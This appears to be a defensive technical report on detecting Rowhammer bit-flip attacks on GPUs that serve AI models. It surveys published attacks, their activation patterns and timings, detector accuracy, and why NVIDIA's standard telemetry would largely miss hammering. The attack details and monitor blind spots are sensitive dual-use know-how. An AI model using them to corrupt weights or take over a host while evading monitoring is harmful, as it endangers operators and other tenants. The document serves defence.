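# Detecting Rowhammer attacks on GPUs that serve AI models

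## How hammering changes GPU memory, and what a monitor could observe

Rowhammer is a weakness of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of ordinary computers and graphics processors (GPUs). DRAM stores data in rows of tiny cells that hold electrical charge. If a program opens a row many thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second, charge leaks from cells in neighboring rows, and some of their bits flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers have studied the effect on ordinary computers since 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed the effect for the first time on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Flipping a single bit in the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of an image classifier reduced its accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

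Cloud companies sometimes rent one GPU to several users at once. An operator serving a model on a shared GPU would want to detect hammering, preferably before the model's answers go wrong. How well they can do this depends on what the attack does to the memory and how much of that they can measure.

### Rows, activations and refresh

A program launched on a GPU is called a GPU kernel, which is different from the kernel at the core of an operating system. A GPU kernel runs as thousands of parallel threads. When a thread reads from memory, the request goes first to a small cache beside the processor core running the thread, then to a larger cache shared by the whole chip. It goes to the DRAM only if neither cache has the data. Lin and colleagues cite measurements from a similar card, on which a read takes about 20 nanoseconds from the small cache, 100 from the large one and 300 from DRAM.

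The DRAM chips contain banks, and each bank contains tens of thousands of rows of one or two kilobytes. The memory controller is the part of the GPU that sends commands to the DRAM. Before it can read any data from a row, it must open, or "activate", the row, which copies the row's entire contents into a buffer shared by all rows in the bank. Further reads from the open row come from the buffer and need no new activation. To reach a different row in the same bank, the controller must close the first row and activate the other. It must wait about 45 nanoseconds between activations in the same bank.

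DRAM cells lose their charge even when idle. The controller therefore sends a refresh command roughly every 1.9 microseconds. Each command recharges a batch of rows, so that every row is recharged once per refresh window. The industry standard for this type of memory gives a window of 32 milliseconds, but Lin and colleagues measured 22 milliseconds on their A6000. At 45 nanoseconds per activation, one bank can go through at most a little under 500,000 activations in those 22 milliseconds, before any given row is due for its next refresh.

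### From activations to flipped bits

Each time a row is activated, charge leaks slightly faster from the cells in neighbouring rows. The next refresh normally restores the lost charge. Hammering means activating a row so often between refreshes that a cell in a neighbouring row loses too much charge and its bit flips. The repeatedly activated row is called the aggressor row, and the row with the flipped bit is called the victim row.

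The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. Researchers reported about 139,000 for DDR3, an older generation of computer memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for a low-power variant. The weakest cell that Lin and colleagues found on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations, and about forty times that many fit in one refresh window.

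Ordinary programs seldom come near such figures, because the caches and the row buffer serve most repeated reads without opening the row again. If a program reads one address a million times, the DRAM row normally opens once and a cache serves the remaining reads. An attacker has to make each read miss the caches and make the row close between reads. A monitor therefore cannot reliably estimate activations by counting reads. For example, a GPU kernel that streams through billions of model weights reads a lot of data but opens each row relatively few times.

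Rows with consecutive numbers are not necessarily physical neighbours. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues traced which rows could flip particular weak cells and found aggressor and victim rows up to seven row numbers apart. Even if software could learn which row was being accessed heavily, it would still need testing to determine whose data lay beside that row.

### TRR and ECC

Memory makers have built a defence into the chips called Target Row Refresh (TRR). It samples the rows that open often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before the damage accumulates. Its tracker can follow only a small number of rows, so attackers overload it by activating many other rows along with the aggressor. They use much of the forty-fold surplus to do this. The makers do not document how TRR works in graphics memory, so an operator cannot count on it for alarms.

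Error-correcting code (ECC) deals with the damage instead. The memory controller stores some extra check bits with each block of data and verifies them at every read. On the cards in question the code can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two. It manages this because any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places:

- After one flip, the stored pattern is one step away from the correct pattern and at least three steps from any other. The controller restores the correct one.
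- After two flips, it is two steps from the correct pattern and possibly two steps from others as well. The controller can establish that the block is wrong but has no way to choose. This is an uncorrectable error.
- After three flips, the pattern may be a single step from a valid but wrong pattern. The controller then "repairs" the block into that wrong pattern and passes it on. The result is silent corruption, meaning that a program uses wrong data and no error appears anywhere.

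*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes what an operator can observe in each case. A corrected flip increments a counter in the background while the GPU kernel keeps running. An uncorrectable error on NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A6000, stops every running GPU kernel and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. Three flips in one block may not appear in the error records.

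On these cards, ECC check bits take up 6.25% of memory, and Lin and colleagues measured that ECC slows machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10%. Manufacturers therefore ship cards with this type of memory with ECC off, and some cloud companies let customers switch it off. Three of the four card models in the GPUThor experiments came from a cloud provider that had ECC off and offered no way to turn it on. Until 2026, turning ECC on stopped every published GPU attack. It no longer does, because GPUThor caused double and triple flips on an A6000 with ECC enabled, but it still makes an attack much harder.

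### GDDR6 and HBM

The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, in which flat chips sit on the circuit board around the processor. NVIDIA's main data-centre AI chips, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of DRAM. Both kinds of memory have banks and rows and need refreshing, so the physics of Rowhammer applies to both.

All the published bit flips occurred in GDDR6 memory. Hu and colleagues tested 25 high-end cards and found nearly all of their A6000s vulnerable. Lin and colleagues later flipped bits on four related models, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They found no flips on newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40, on cards with the faster GDDR6X variant, or on an HBM2 data-centre card, the A30. The earlier GPUHammer experiments also produced no flips on an A100. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA reported in its August 2026 security notice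 that the patterns that worked on the four workstation cards caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested.

HBM may still be vulnerable. Researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, a figure Lin and colleagues cite. They suggest that the A100 may have more robust cells, or a different version of TRR that defeats their patterns. Its memory also has on-chip ECC, which could have corrected single flips before anybody noticed them. The H100 and the RTX 5090 gaming card have on-chip ECC too. On their project page, Lin and colleagues say that it probably hides single flips on those cards, but that patterns that flip several bits at once might get through. So far, several attacks have been demonstrated on cheaper Ampere workstation cards, but none on GPUs with HBM.

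### Who is in a position to hammer

The attacker in this research is a user who can launch their own GPU kernels but has no administrator rights or physical access to the machine. They may be in one of two situations.

In a shared deployment, attacker and victim use the same card through time-slicing, in which the GPU alternates between users' kernels while the data of both stays in memory. Lin and colleagues give a default slice of 250 milliseconds, long enough for about eleven refresh windows of 22 milliseconds each. The attacker hammers rows in their own memory that happen to be next to rows holding the victim's weights. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that users of a time-sliced card have no memory or fault isolation from each other. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning, but also recommends the method for inference services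 that sit idle between requests, as much small-scale model serving does.

Lin and colleagues expect two NVIDIA features to block their attack on another tenant's data, though they did not test this. Multi-Instance GPU divides the memory so that different users' data never shares a bank, and confidential-computing mode gives whole GPUs to a single customer.

The attacker may also have the card to themselves and want control of the machine. They then target the GPU's page tables, which record the physical memory that each program's addresses refer to and are stored in the same DRAM as other data. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, a flipped bit in a page table gave an ordinary user read and write access to all of the GPU's memory and then to all of the host computer's memory. This attack works even when no victim's model is running on the card, and an operator who guards only the weights would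 miss it.

A customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model is in neither situation. OSG (2026), a body that pools computing resources for research, passed on NVIDIA's guidance about GPUThor to its members and noted that exploitation requires the ability to run crafted workloads on a susceptible GPU. A prompt supplies only text, and the operator's software determines which GPU kernels process that text, where in memory the data goes and in what order the kernels read it. To hammer memory through prompts, a customer would need one that made the operator's kernels bypass the caches and reopen one chosen row more than ten thousand times in a few hundredths of a second. None of the published attacks attempts anything like this. A customer could run crafted workloads if the service let customers upload their own GPU code, or if the customer broke into the serving software and could launch GPU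 kernels from there.

### The victim's bits change without a write

Hammering can change a model's weights without any program writing to them, so a monitor that watches for unusual writes to the weights would miss it.

The published GPU attacks hammer with reads. A row is activated before a read or a write, and the activation disturbs neighbouring rows. The attacker reads their own memory, so no program breaks an access rule, and none sends a write command to the victim row. The weights change because charge has leaked out of a memory cell. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that the interference causes errors in regions of memory that the attacker has not directly accessed. Access permissions cannot prevent this, and a complete log of every write on the GPU would not record the change.

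### Four signals

That leaves four things a monitor might observe, and they appear at different stages of an attack.

The earliest signal is the activation pattern, in which a small set of rows in one bank opens thousands of times per refresh window. It is the most valuable signal because it is the only one that exists before a bit flips, but it is also the hardest to measure. The commands travel between the processor and memory chips soldered to the same board, and there is no easy way to tap them. Saileshwar told the University of Toronto that working on GPUs was "like hammering blind", since the team could observe only the eventual flips. Operators would have to infer the activations from performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as instructions executed or memory sectors read.

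With ECC on, a GPU can report memory errors, but only after the first bit has flipped. OSG relayed guidance that administrators should watch for corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected GPU resets, and row remapping, which permanently replaces a faulty row with a spare. These records already exist, and collecting them adds almost no overhead. But memory also fails for other reasons, so an error doesn't prove an attack, and silent corruption never appears in the records.

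An operator can detect memory contents that changed without a write, with or without ECC. A served model's weights should stay exactly the same between requests, so the operator can compute a checksum, a short number derived from the data, when loading the model and compare it with one computed later. A difference shows that something altered the weights, but not what. The method does not suit the intermediate results of a calculation, which change constantly and so have no fixed original to compare with. It also detects changes only after they happen, when the model may already have answered requests with damaged weights.

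Writes through corrupted page tables come after the hammering, and only in attacks that aim to control the machine. Once a flipped bit has redirected a page-table entry, the attacker can write to memory that belongs to others. In GPUBreach, an attack of this type, an unprivileged process first gains the ability to read and write any GPU memory, then uses bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host computer, according to Saileshwar, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The GPU treats these writes as valid because the corrupted page table permits them. A monitor would have to detect that the table no longer matches what the driver set up, or that a program has written to physical memory it does not own.

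An attack on a neighbour's weights and an attack on page tables therefore leave different traces. An attacker can corrupt the weights without ever making a forbidden write, or corrupt page tables without touching any weights. The only traces common to both are the activation pattern and, where ECC is on, perhaps some memory errors.

### Judging a detector

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. Both rates are needed to judge accuracy, because a detector that flags every run has a perfect true-positive rate.

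Even the pair does not tell an operator how much to trust an alarm. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that really are attacks. Suppose a cloud company checks a million GPU jobs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Jobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless jobs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
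| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, with base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are real is

TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, and the false-positive rate decides nearly everything. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% in this example would leave about 100 false alarms beside the 99 real ones. Raising the true-positive rate from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm. The attacks described here are laboratory demonstrations, so the true base rate on rented GPUs is a guess, but presumably it is far below the one in ten thousand assumed above.

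The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a run. A detector that makes a decision in every refresh window makes between 2.7 and 3.9 million decisions a day on each card. If it raises a false alarm in one window per million, the operator still gets about three or four false alarms per card per day.

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. The acceptable delay depends on what the alarm is meant to prevent. To prevent the first flip, a detector must raise the alarm in less than one refresh window, so within 22 to 32 milliseconds at most. To prevent a takeover of the machine, it may have much longer, because attackers first have to find the weak cells on a particular card. On the A6000 with ECC enabled, Lin and colleagues needed about four days to find flips they could use, then under two minutes to gain arbitrary read and write access to memory.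 A detector that takes an hour to raise an alarm could therefore catch such a search days before it finished, but it would be useless against an attacker who had already searched that card during an earlier rental.

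## The access patterns of published GPU attacks

Most of the evidence on the activation patterns a detector should look for comes from four attacks published in 2025 and 2026: GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor. GPUBreach, the page-table attack mentioned above, hammers in much the same way as GPUHammer.

### The GPUHammer campaign

In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues ran many threads in parallel, so that another request was already waiting whenever the bank became free. They measured about 620,000 activations per 32 milliseconds, out of a possible 700,000. A single thread causes only about 100,000 in that time, because it waits about 300 nanoseconds for every read. An attacker must also spread its activations over many rows to get past TRR. With 20 rows, a single thread activates each one about 5,000 times, which is too few to flip a bit on these cards.

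The A6000's 22-millisecond window has room for just under 500,000 activations, which matches the paper's figure. The patterns that flipped bits made 393,000 activations per window because they had to leave gaps for the refresh commands. Spread over 24 rows, that is about 16,000 activations per row, only a third more than the weakest cell needed to flip.

The team hammered four banks on each of three cards: the A6000, a cloud A100 with HBM2e memory, and a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6. They hammered each set of rows for 128 milliseconds, and each bank took 30 hours. The A6000 produced eight bit flips, with at least one in every bank and no two in the same row. The other two cards produced none.

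Bits flipped only when the pattern had enough rows. The campaign used patterns of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 rows. All eight flips appeared with 24 rows, one of them also appeared with 20, and none appeared with fewer. Lin and colleagues then tried to reproduce one of these flips with patterns of every size between 8 and 24 rows. It never appeared with 16 or fewer rows and appeared consistently with 17 or more. They concluded that TRR on this card can track 16 rows per bank.

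Most rows in such a pattern are therefore decoys that fill the tracker. Each of the eight flips required only a single aggressor on one side of the victim, and the decoys could be random rows from the same bank.

### How the flip rate rose

Later attacks produced many more flips. In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues compiled the following rates, all with ECC off. The figures for the earlier attacks come from the original papers.

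| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte | Activations of aggressors compared with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Equal |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | Higher by design, but disputed |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Equal |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Equal, with two aggressors |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | Higher |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | Higher |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | Higher |
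| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Higher |

GDDRHammer's gain came largely from hammering the rows on both sides of the victim row. Hu and colleagues found that the weak cells they tested flipped after about 8,500 activations with this method, compared with about 13,000 when hammering from one side. They also hammered several banks at once and got the best results with six.

GPUThor activates the aggressors more often than the decoys. This is difficult because the GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into one activation. Lin and colleagues found a way to prevent the merging and worked out how often TRR acts, which let them give the aggressor more of each refresh window without TRR detecting it. One aggressor can then receive up to 110,000 activations per window, 6.6 times as many as in GPUHammer. The number of flips rose by a much larger factor, presumably because few cells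 are weak enough to flip at 16,000 activations, while very many flip at 110,000.

Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, had already described a pattern that activates two chosen rows more often. Lin and colleagues doubt that it worked as intended. In their timing tests, the GPU merged repeated requests of the kind GeForge makes, and GeForge's flip rate on the A6000 is close to GPUHammer's. This evidence is indirect, but I would expect a much higher rate if the extra activations had reached the memory. GeForge did cause many flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop gaming card. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a count of 1,171.

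The GPUThor abstract reports an increase of up to 23,500 times over earlier attacks, but that figure compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. The paper also compares both patterns on the same cards, which is fairer. GPUThor's pattern raised the total from 22 flips to 57,247 on the A6000 (2,602 times as many) and from 658 to 94,389 on the A5000 (143 times as many).

Cards of the same model also differ greatly. Hu and colleagues ran their attack for six hours on each of 16 vulnerable A6000s and found between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. The difference between 16 and 18 in the table is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap between those figures and GPUThor's is far too large for variation between cards to explain.

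### From 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes

The GPUThor paper reports that the time to attack an A6000 fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. These figures cover a complete attack on the page tables with ECC off, and finding a usable flip is only one part of it:

| Step on the A6000 | GPUHammer pattern | GPUThor pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which addresses share a bank | 90 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Finding a usable flip | 20.4 hours | 0.3 minutes |
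| Taking control of memory | 0.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Total | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

Searching for a flip therefore took about 20 seconds instead of most of a day. The gain was smaller on the A5000, where the older pattern already finds flips quickly. The time for the whole attack there fell from 6.9 minutes to 0.6 minutes.

A 20-second attack, unlike the four-day search with ECC on, is over too soon for a slow detector. A monitor that collects data once a minute might get only one reading during it. But 20 seconds is about 800 refresh windows, so a detector that can measure activations in every window has many chances to catch the attack.

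### What the hammering programs have in common

In every published attack, one or two rows in a bank open more than ten thousand times per refresh window. GPUHammer does this in one bank, while GDDRHammer repeats its pattern in up to six banks at the same time. A detector should therefore count activations separately for each bank, without assuming that the rest of the memory has little activity.

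The reads also have to reach the DRAM every time. To ensure this, GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUThor all use an instruction, available since the Ampere generation, that removes data from the GPU's shared cache. An operator who can inspect customers' programs could search for this instruction, but it is documented and legitimate programs may use it too. An attacker may also be able to push data out of the cache in other ways, such as by reading a lot of other data.

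These three attacks also synchronize with the memory's refresh commands. Every 1.4 microseconds on the A6000, the GPUHammer program issues up to 24 activations and then pauses briefly for the refresh. This regular pattern would be distinctive, but only an instrument that takes several samples per microsecond could detect it.

The hammering itself uses very little of the GPU's capacity. GPUHammer's 24-row pattern uses 24 active threads on one of the card's roughly 80 processor cores. If each read fetches 32 bytes, the traffic is about half a gigabyte per second, while the card's memory can deliver several hundred. A monitor that looks for unusually heavy memory traffic would therefore detect almost nothing.

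All the published attacks repeat their patterns over many refresh windows. GPUHammer hammers each set of rows for five or six windows and GDDRHammer for ten, and a full search can continue for hours. A bit flip does not require this repetition, since the activations that cause it must all fall within one window. Attackers repeat the pattern because a given attempt often fails and because they are still looking for weak cells. An attacker who already knows a cell that flips reliably might need only a short burst, which a detector that waits for minutes of sustained hammering could miss.

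Attackers' programs also do other things that might help a monitor identify a search for bit flips. Before hammering, they time pairs of reads to learn which addresses lie in the same bank. GPUHammer took four hours per bank to do this, while GPUThor, which needs far fewer rows, takes half a minute. During the search, the programs fill rows with known values, hammer, and read the values back to look for changes.

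### Why a fixed signature would age badly

A fixed signature is a rule that matches the details of a known attack. A strict signature written for GPUHammer in 2025 would match 24 rows in a single bank that each open about 16,000 times per window. It would miss GDDRHammer, which has two true aggressors and works in several banks. It would also miss GPUThor, whose aggressor opens many times more often than its decoys and whose decoy activations can be spread over hundreds of rows.

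These changes would have been hard to predict. Hu and colleagues tested patterns that activated aggressors more often or ran across two refresh intervals, and concluded that their simpler pattern was best. Within months, GPUThor used longer patterns that activated aggressors more often, and reached a flip rate 151 times as high as theirs on the same card model.

A more durable rule would use the physical condition that all these attacks had to meet, which is that a row next to the victim opens thousands of times within one refresh window. The order of the reads and the number of decoys would then not matter. The threshold would matter a great deal:

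- An alarm at 20,000 activations per row would catch GPUThor, at up to 110,000, but miss GPUHammer, at about 16,000.
- An alarm at 12,000 would catch both at full speed. It could still miss a slower attack from both sides, since 8,500 activations were enough for the cells that Hu and colleagues tested.
- An alarm at 5,000 would leave some margin for weaker cells on other cards, at the price of more false alarms if ordinary programs ever reach that figure.

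Future attacks may also need fewer activations. Lin and colleagues mention RowPress, a related effect known from ordinary computer memory, in which keeping a row open for longer reduces the number of activations needed to disturb its neighbours. None of the GPU attacks described here is reported to use it.

### Ordinary programs that reopen rows

Whether such an activation threshold is practical depends on how often harmless programs reopen their busiest row. The GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUThor papers do not measure this, so the threshold's false-alarm rate on a GPU is unknown, although the way the memory works sets rough limits on it.

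Running a model mostly means reading its weights in order. A row on the A6000 holds two kilobytes, or 64 pieces of 32 bytes. Even if the row closed after every piece, one pass through the weights would open it only 64 times. Ten passes within one refresh window would open it 640 times, far below any of the thresholds above.

Programs with irregular lookups resemble hammering more closely. Recommendation systems look up entries in huge tables, with one entry per product or user, and graph programs jump between distant places in memory. Many of these reads miss the caches and open a new row, as hammering does, but they usually spread over many rows. A bank on the A6000 has about 65,000 rows, so even at the maximum of nearly 500,000 activations per window, evenly spread lookups would open each row only seven or eight times.

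In real use, some entries are looked up much more often than others. A popular entry normally stays in the cache, so lookups don't reopen its row. But if other traffic keeps pushing the entry out, for instance because the card is also streaming the weights of a large model, each new lookup could reopen the row. This would have to happen every 2.6 microseconds throughout the 22-millisecond window to reach 8,500 activations. That seems unlikely for most programs, but I don't think it can be ruled out without measurements.

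Memory tests and benchmarks are a more obvious source of false alarms. A program that measures DRAM latency may deliberately bypass the caches and alternate between rows, and a customer may have good reasons to run one. An operator could treat these programs as known exceptions. For the lookup programs, someone would need to record the memory accesses of real serving workloads, replay them in a memory simulator and count how often the busiest row opens.

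### Which cards have shown flips

The published tests cover the following hardware:

| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards without flips in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | None | A30 |
| HBM2e | None | A100 |

GPUThor's patterns caused no flips on the A10, a data-centre card of the same generation as the A6000, with the same memory type and processor design. An operator therefore cannot tell from generation and memory type alone whether a card is vulnerable. Knowing the model is not enough either, since one of the 17 A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested showed no flips.

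It is also unclear how well the results carry over to GDDR6 chips from makers other than Samsung. All 25 cards in the GDDRHammer study used Samsung memory, as did the A6000 in the GPUThor experiments. The cloud provider's settings hid the memory manufacturer on the other three GPUThor cards.

Some of the negative results are stronger evidence than others. Lin and colleagues tried every intensity of their attack on the additional cards in the GPUThor paper, but they tested only one gigabyte of memory per card and used patterns designed around the TRR of the vulnerable cards. Their paper reports no such test of the A100. The published campaign on that card used the older GPUHammer pattern, which found just eight flips on an A6000 now known to be highly vulnerable. NVIDIA itself reported no flips on HBM2e devices, which is somewhat reassuring about the A100.

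Evidence on GDDR6X is more limited than it first appears. Hu and colleagues found no bit flips on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards and described their memory as GDDR6X, but the GPUThor paper appears to count the same series as GDDR6. If GPUThor is right, the RTX 4090 is the only GDDR6X card in the table.

The only report on GDDR7, the memory in the newest gaming cards, is secondhand. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, GDDR6X and GDDR7 cards withstood the attacks, but the GDDRHammer paper lists no GDDR7 card. The GDDRHammer, GPUHammer and GPUThor papers report no tests of HBM3, the memory in the H100.

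## What standard GPU telemetry shows on a serving machine

Suppose an operator serves a language model on an RTX A6000 and lets a second customer use the same card through time-slicing, and that customer starts hammering. The operator already has NVIDIA's monitoring tools, and most serving machines continuously collect at least some of their readings. If any of those readings changed clearly during hammering, the operator could detect the attack with little extra work.

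### The usual tools

The operator can draw on five sources of data:

- NVML (NVIDIA Management Library) supplies basic readings such as temperature, memory use and utilization. The command `nvidia-smi` prints them.
- DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) collects more detailed activity metrics from many GPUs and passes them to dashboards.
- Xid messages are numbered error reports that the driver writes to the system log.
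- CUPTI (CUDA Profiling Tools Interface) is a library that reads performance counters while GPU kernels run. CUDA is NVIDIA's programming platform.
- Nsight Systems is a profiler with which developers record a detailed timeline of a program's behaviour.

| Tool | What it measures | Finest interval | Whose work it covers | Privileges | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML, `nvidia-smi` | Share of time the GPU and its memory were busy | 1/6 to 1 second | Whole card, with a breakdown by process | None for basic readings | Not quantified |
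| DCGM | Average activity of cores, memory and links | 100 milliseconds | Whole card, or one partition under Multi-Instance GPU | Administrator | "Low", without a figure |
| Xid | Faults that the driver detects | None, since each fault produces a message | Whole card | Access to the system log | Practically none |
| CUPTI | Instructions, cache hits, memory traffic | Usually one GPU kernel | The program that the profiler runs inside | Administrator by default | "Low", but some metrics require repeated runs |
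| Nsight Systems | Core activity, cache hits, memory bandwidth | 5 microseconds | Whole card | Administrator by default | Not quantified |

NVML's two utilization readings measure time. According to NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, one is the percentage of the sample period during which at least one GPU kernel was running, and the other is the percentage during which the card was reading or writing its memory. The 24 threads of a GPUHammer pattern would push the first reading to 100%, just as a busy language model does. The definition of the memory reading doesn't distinguish between slow reads from one bank and reads at full speed. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), NVML can also report compute and memory utilization by process number, which would help an operator find the owner of a program that something else had already flagged as suspicious.

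On Hopper and later cards, NVML also offers a more precise set of metrics called GPM. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, used it for four weeks on 208 H100s in production at RWTH Aachen University, taking one reading a minute. GPM's counters run continuously, so a short burst between two readings still affects the average. But the raw readings for two metrics of core activity differed from a more exact profiler's by 28 and 9 percentage points on average. The team traced this to changes in clock frequency and applied a correction that reduced the differences to about 2 and 1 points. The cards on which researchers have flipped bits belong to the older Ampere generation, which does not support GPM.

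DCGM works on older cards, though the available metrics vary by model. Its most relevant metric is the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from the card's memory. NVIDIA's *Profiling* gives about 80% as the highest value achievable in practice. It also states that the values are averages over an interval and do not identify the GPU kernel responsible. DCGM takes a reading every second by default.

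Dashboards may receive far fewer readings. DCGM Exporter, which publishes DCGM's readings to other monitoring software, collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. GPUThor's 20-second search for a usable bit flip could start and finish between two collections.

Xid messages appear only when something goes wrong. For example, Xid 48 reports an uncorrectable memory error, and Xid 31 reports that a program used an address for which the GPU has no valid mapping. *DCGM Metrics*, from the documentation of the cluster-management toolkit Omnia, lists Xid events, ECC errors and retired memory pages among DCGM's fields, so an operator can collect all three through DCGM. Hammering produces no Xid message unless it flips a bit and the flip causes a fault. With ECC off, a flipped bit in a model weight causes no fault, but one in a page-table entry might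 lead to an invalid address and so to an Xid 31.

CUPTI gives much more detail, but mainly about the program that uses it. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *ShadowScope* that it can profile only GPU kernels in the same context as the profiler. A context is the state that the driver keeps for one program's use of the GPU. An operator who adds CUPTI to the serving software therefore monitors the victim and would have to infer the attack from disturbances in the victim's readings, which is how the ShadowScope detector works.

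CUPTI is also awkward to use during serving. The GPU has too few counter registers to record every metric at once. The usual solution, described in NVIDIA's CUPTI documentation, is to run the same kernel several times and record different counters each time. This is acceptable during development, but it would noticeably delay a chatbot's answers to customers, so the operator would have to choose a small set of counters that fits into a single run. CUPTI's main profiling interface also does not work in confidential-computing mode or under Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes run kernels concurrently.

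Nsight Systems is the fastest of the five. It can take between 10 and 200,000 readings per second, with a default of 10,000, according to NVIDIA's *User Guide*. One 22-millisecond refresh window contains 220 readings at the default rate and 4,400 at the maximum. Even the maximum rate, one reading every 5 microseconds, is too slow to show the pauses that occur every 1.4 microseconds in GPUHammer's activations.

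NVIDIA designed Nsight Systems for recording sessions, and leaving it running would cause several problems. It limits the memory available for readings, so a high sampling rate can leave gaps in the record. Only one tool at a time can use the counters, so the operator must pause DCGM first. During the pause, DCGM returns blank values for its profiling metrics on every GPU that the same DCGM service manages, not only the one under investigation.

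### Why a bandwidth graph hardly moves

Memory bandwidth seems the obvious reading to watch, since hammering consists of reading memory as fast as one bank allows. But one bank allows very little. At the theoretical maximum, an attacker makes about 500,000 activations in a 22-millisecond refresh window. If each activation delivers one 32-byte piece of data, the traffic is

500,000 × 32 bytes / 0.022 seconds ≈ 0.73 gigabytes per second.

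Lin and colleagues give the width of the A6000's memory bus as 384 bits, or 48 bytes. Each of the 384 lines transfers 16 gigabits per second, so the card can move 48 × 16 = 768 gigabytes per second, which matches NVIDIA's specification. Hammering uses slightly less than 0.1% of that bandwidth.

The result depends on how much data the GPU fetches per activation, on the number of banks and on the rate of hammering. It also assumes that hammering continues throughout the interval over which the tool averages. Other plausible values give the following:

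| Case | Traffic (GB/s) | Share of 768 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, maximum rate, 32 bytes per activation | 0.73 | 0.09% |
| GPUHammer's rate of 393,000 activations per window | 0.57 | 0.07% |
| Maximum rate, 128 bytes per activation | 2.9 | 0.4% |
| Six banks at the maximum rate, 32 bytes | 4.4 | 0.6% |
| Six banks at the maximum rate, 128 bytes | 17 | 2.3% |

The last case is more an upper limit for six banks than a realistic estimate, because it assumes that the attacker reaches the full rate in all six at once and that the GPU fetches a whole 128-byte cache line every time.

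The memory traffic from serving a model easily masks traffic on this scale. A language model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, and the GPU reads nearly all of it each time it generates a token (a word or part of a word). On an A6000, that takes at least 18 milliseconds at full bandwidth. Hammering one bank for a second moves about a twentieth of the data read for one token. The graph rises and falls by far more than that whenever requests arrive or finish.

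Rounding may hide the remaining signal from hammering. Nsight Systems exports metric values as whole percentages, so 0.09% becomes zero. DCGM's sample output shows fractions to three decimal places, so hammering on an otherwise idle card would appear as 0.001.

### No public counter for row activations

A count of row activations would be much more useful than bandwidth, but NVIDIA's public tools do not appear to offer one per row, per bank or even for the whole card. For the Volta generation, which is older than Ampere, the CUPTI documentation lists memory metrics for bytes and 32-byte sectors read and written, throughput, and utilization. Almusaddar and colleagues categorized the 82 events that CUPTI supports on Volta, and the DRAM events count only sectors. The Nsight Systems guide also covers newer chips, including the A6000's family, and lists read bandwidth, write bandwidth and cache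 hit rates. NVML and DCGM report only how busy the memory was.

The readings are also coarse. On a Tesla V100, Almusaddar and colleagues received 16 separate values per sample for a DRAM event. The A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory would contain 384 banks if each bank had about 65,000 two-kilobyte rows. If 16 values covered that memory, each would combine 24 banks.

A counter of row activations across the whole card would be a poor detector of hammering. Hammering one bank at full speed causes about 23 million activations per second. A model that streams its weights at 768 gigabytes per second causes about 375 million, even if each two-kilobyte row opens only once, so hammering amounts to only 6% of what ordinary serving produces.

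A counter for each bank would make hammering much easier to detect. Streaming causes 375 million activations per second across 384 banks, or about one million per bank, and a hammered bank would have 23 times as many. The gap would be smaller if rows closed and reopened during streaming. A program with irregular lookups could keep one bank fully busy by chance. To tell that program from an attack, the operator would need to know whether the activations fell on a few rows or on thousands.

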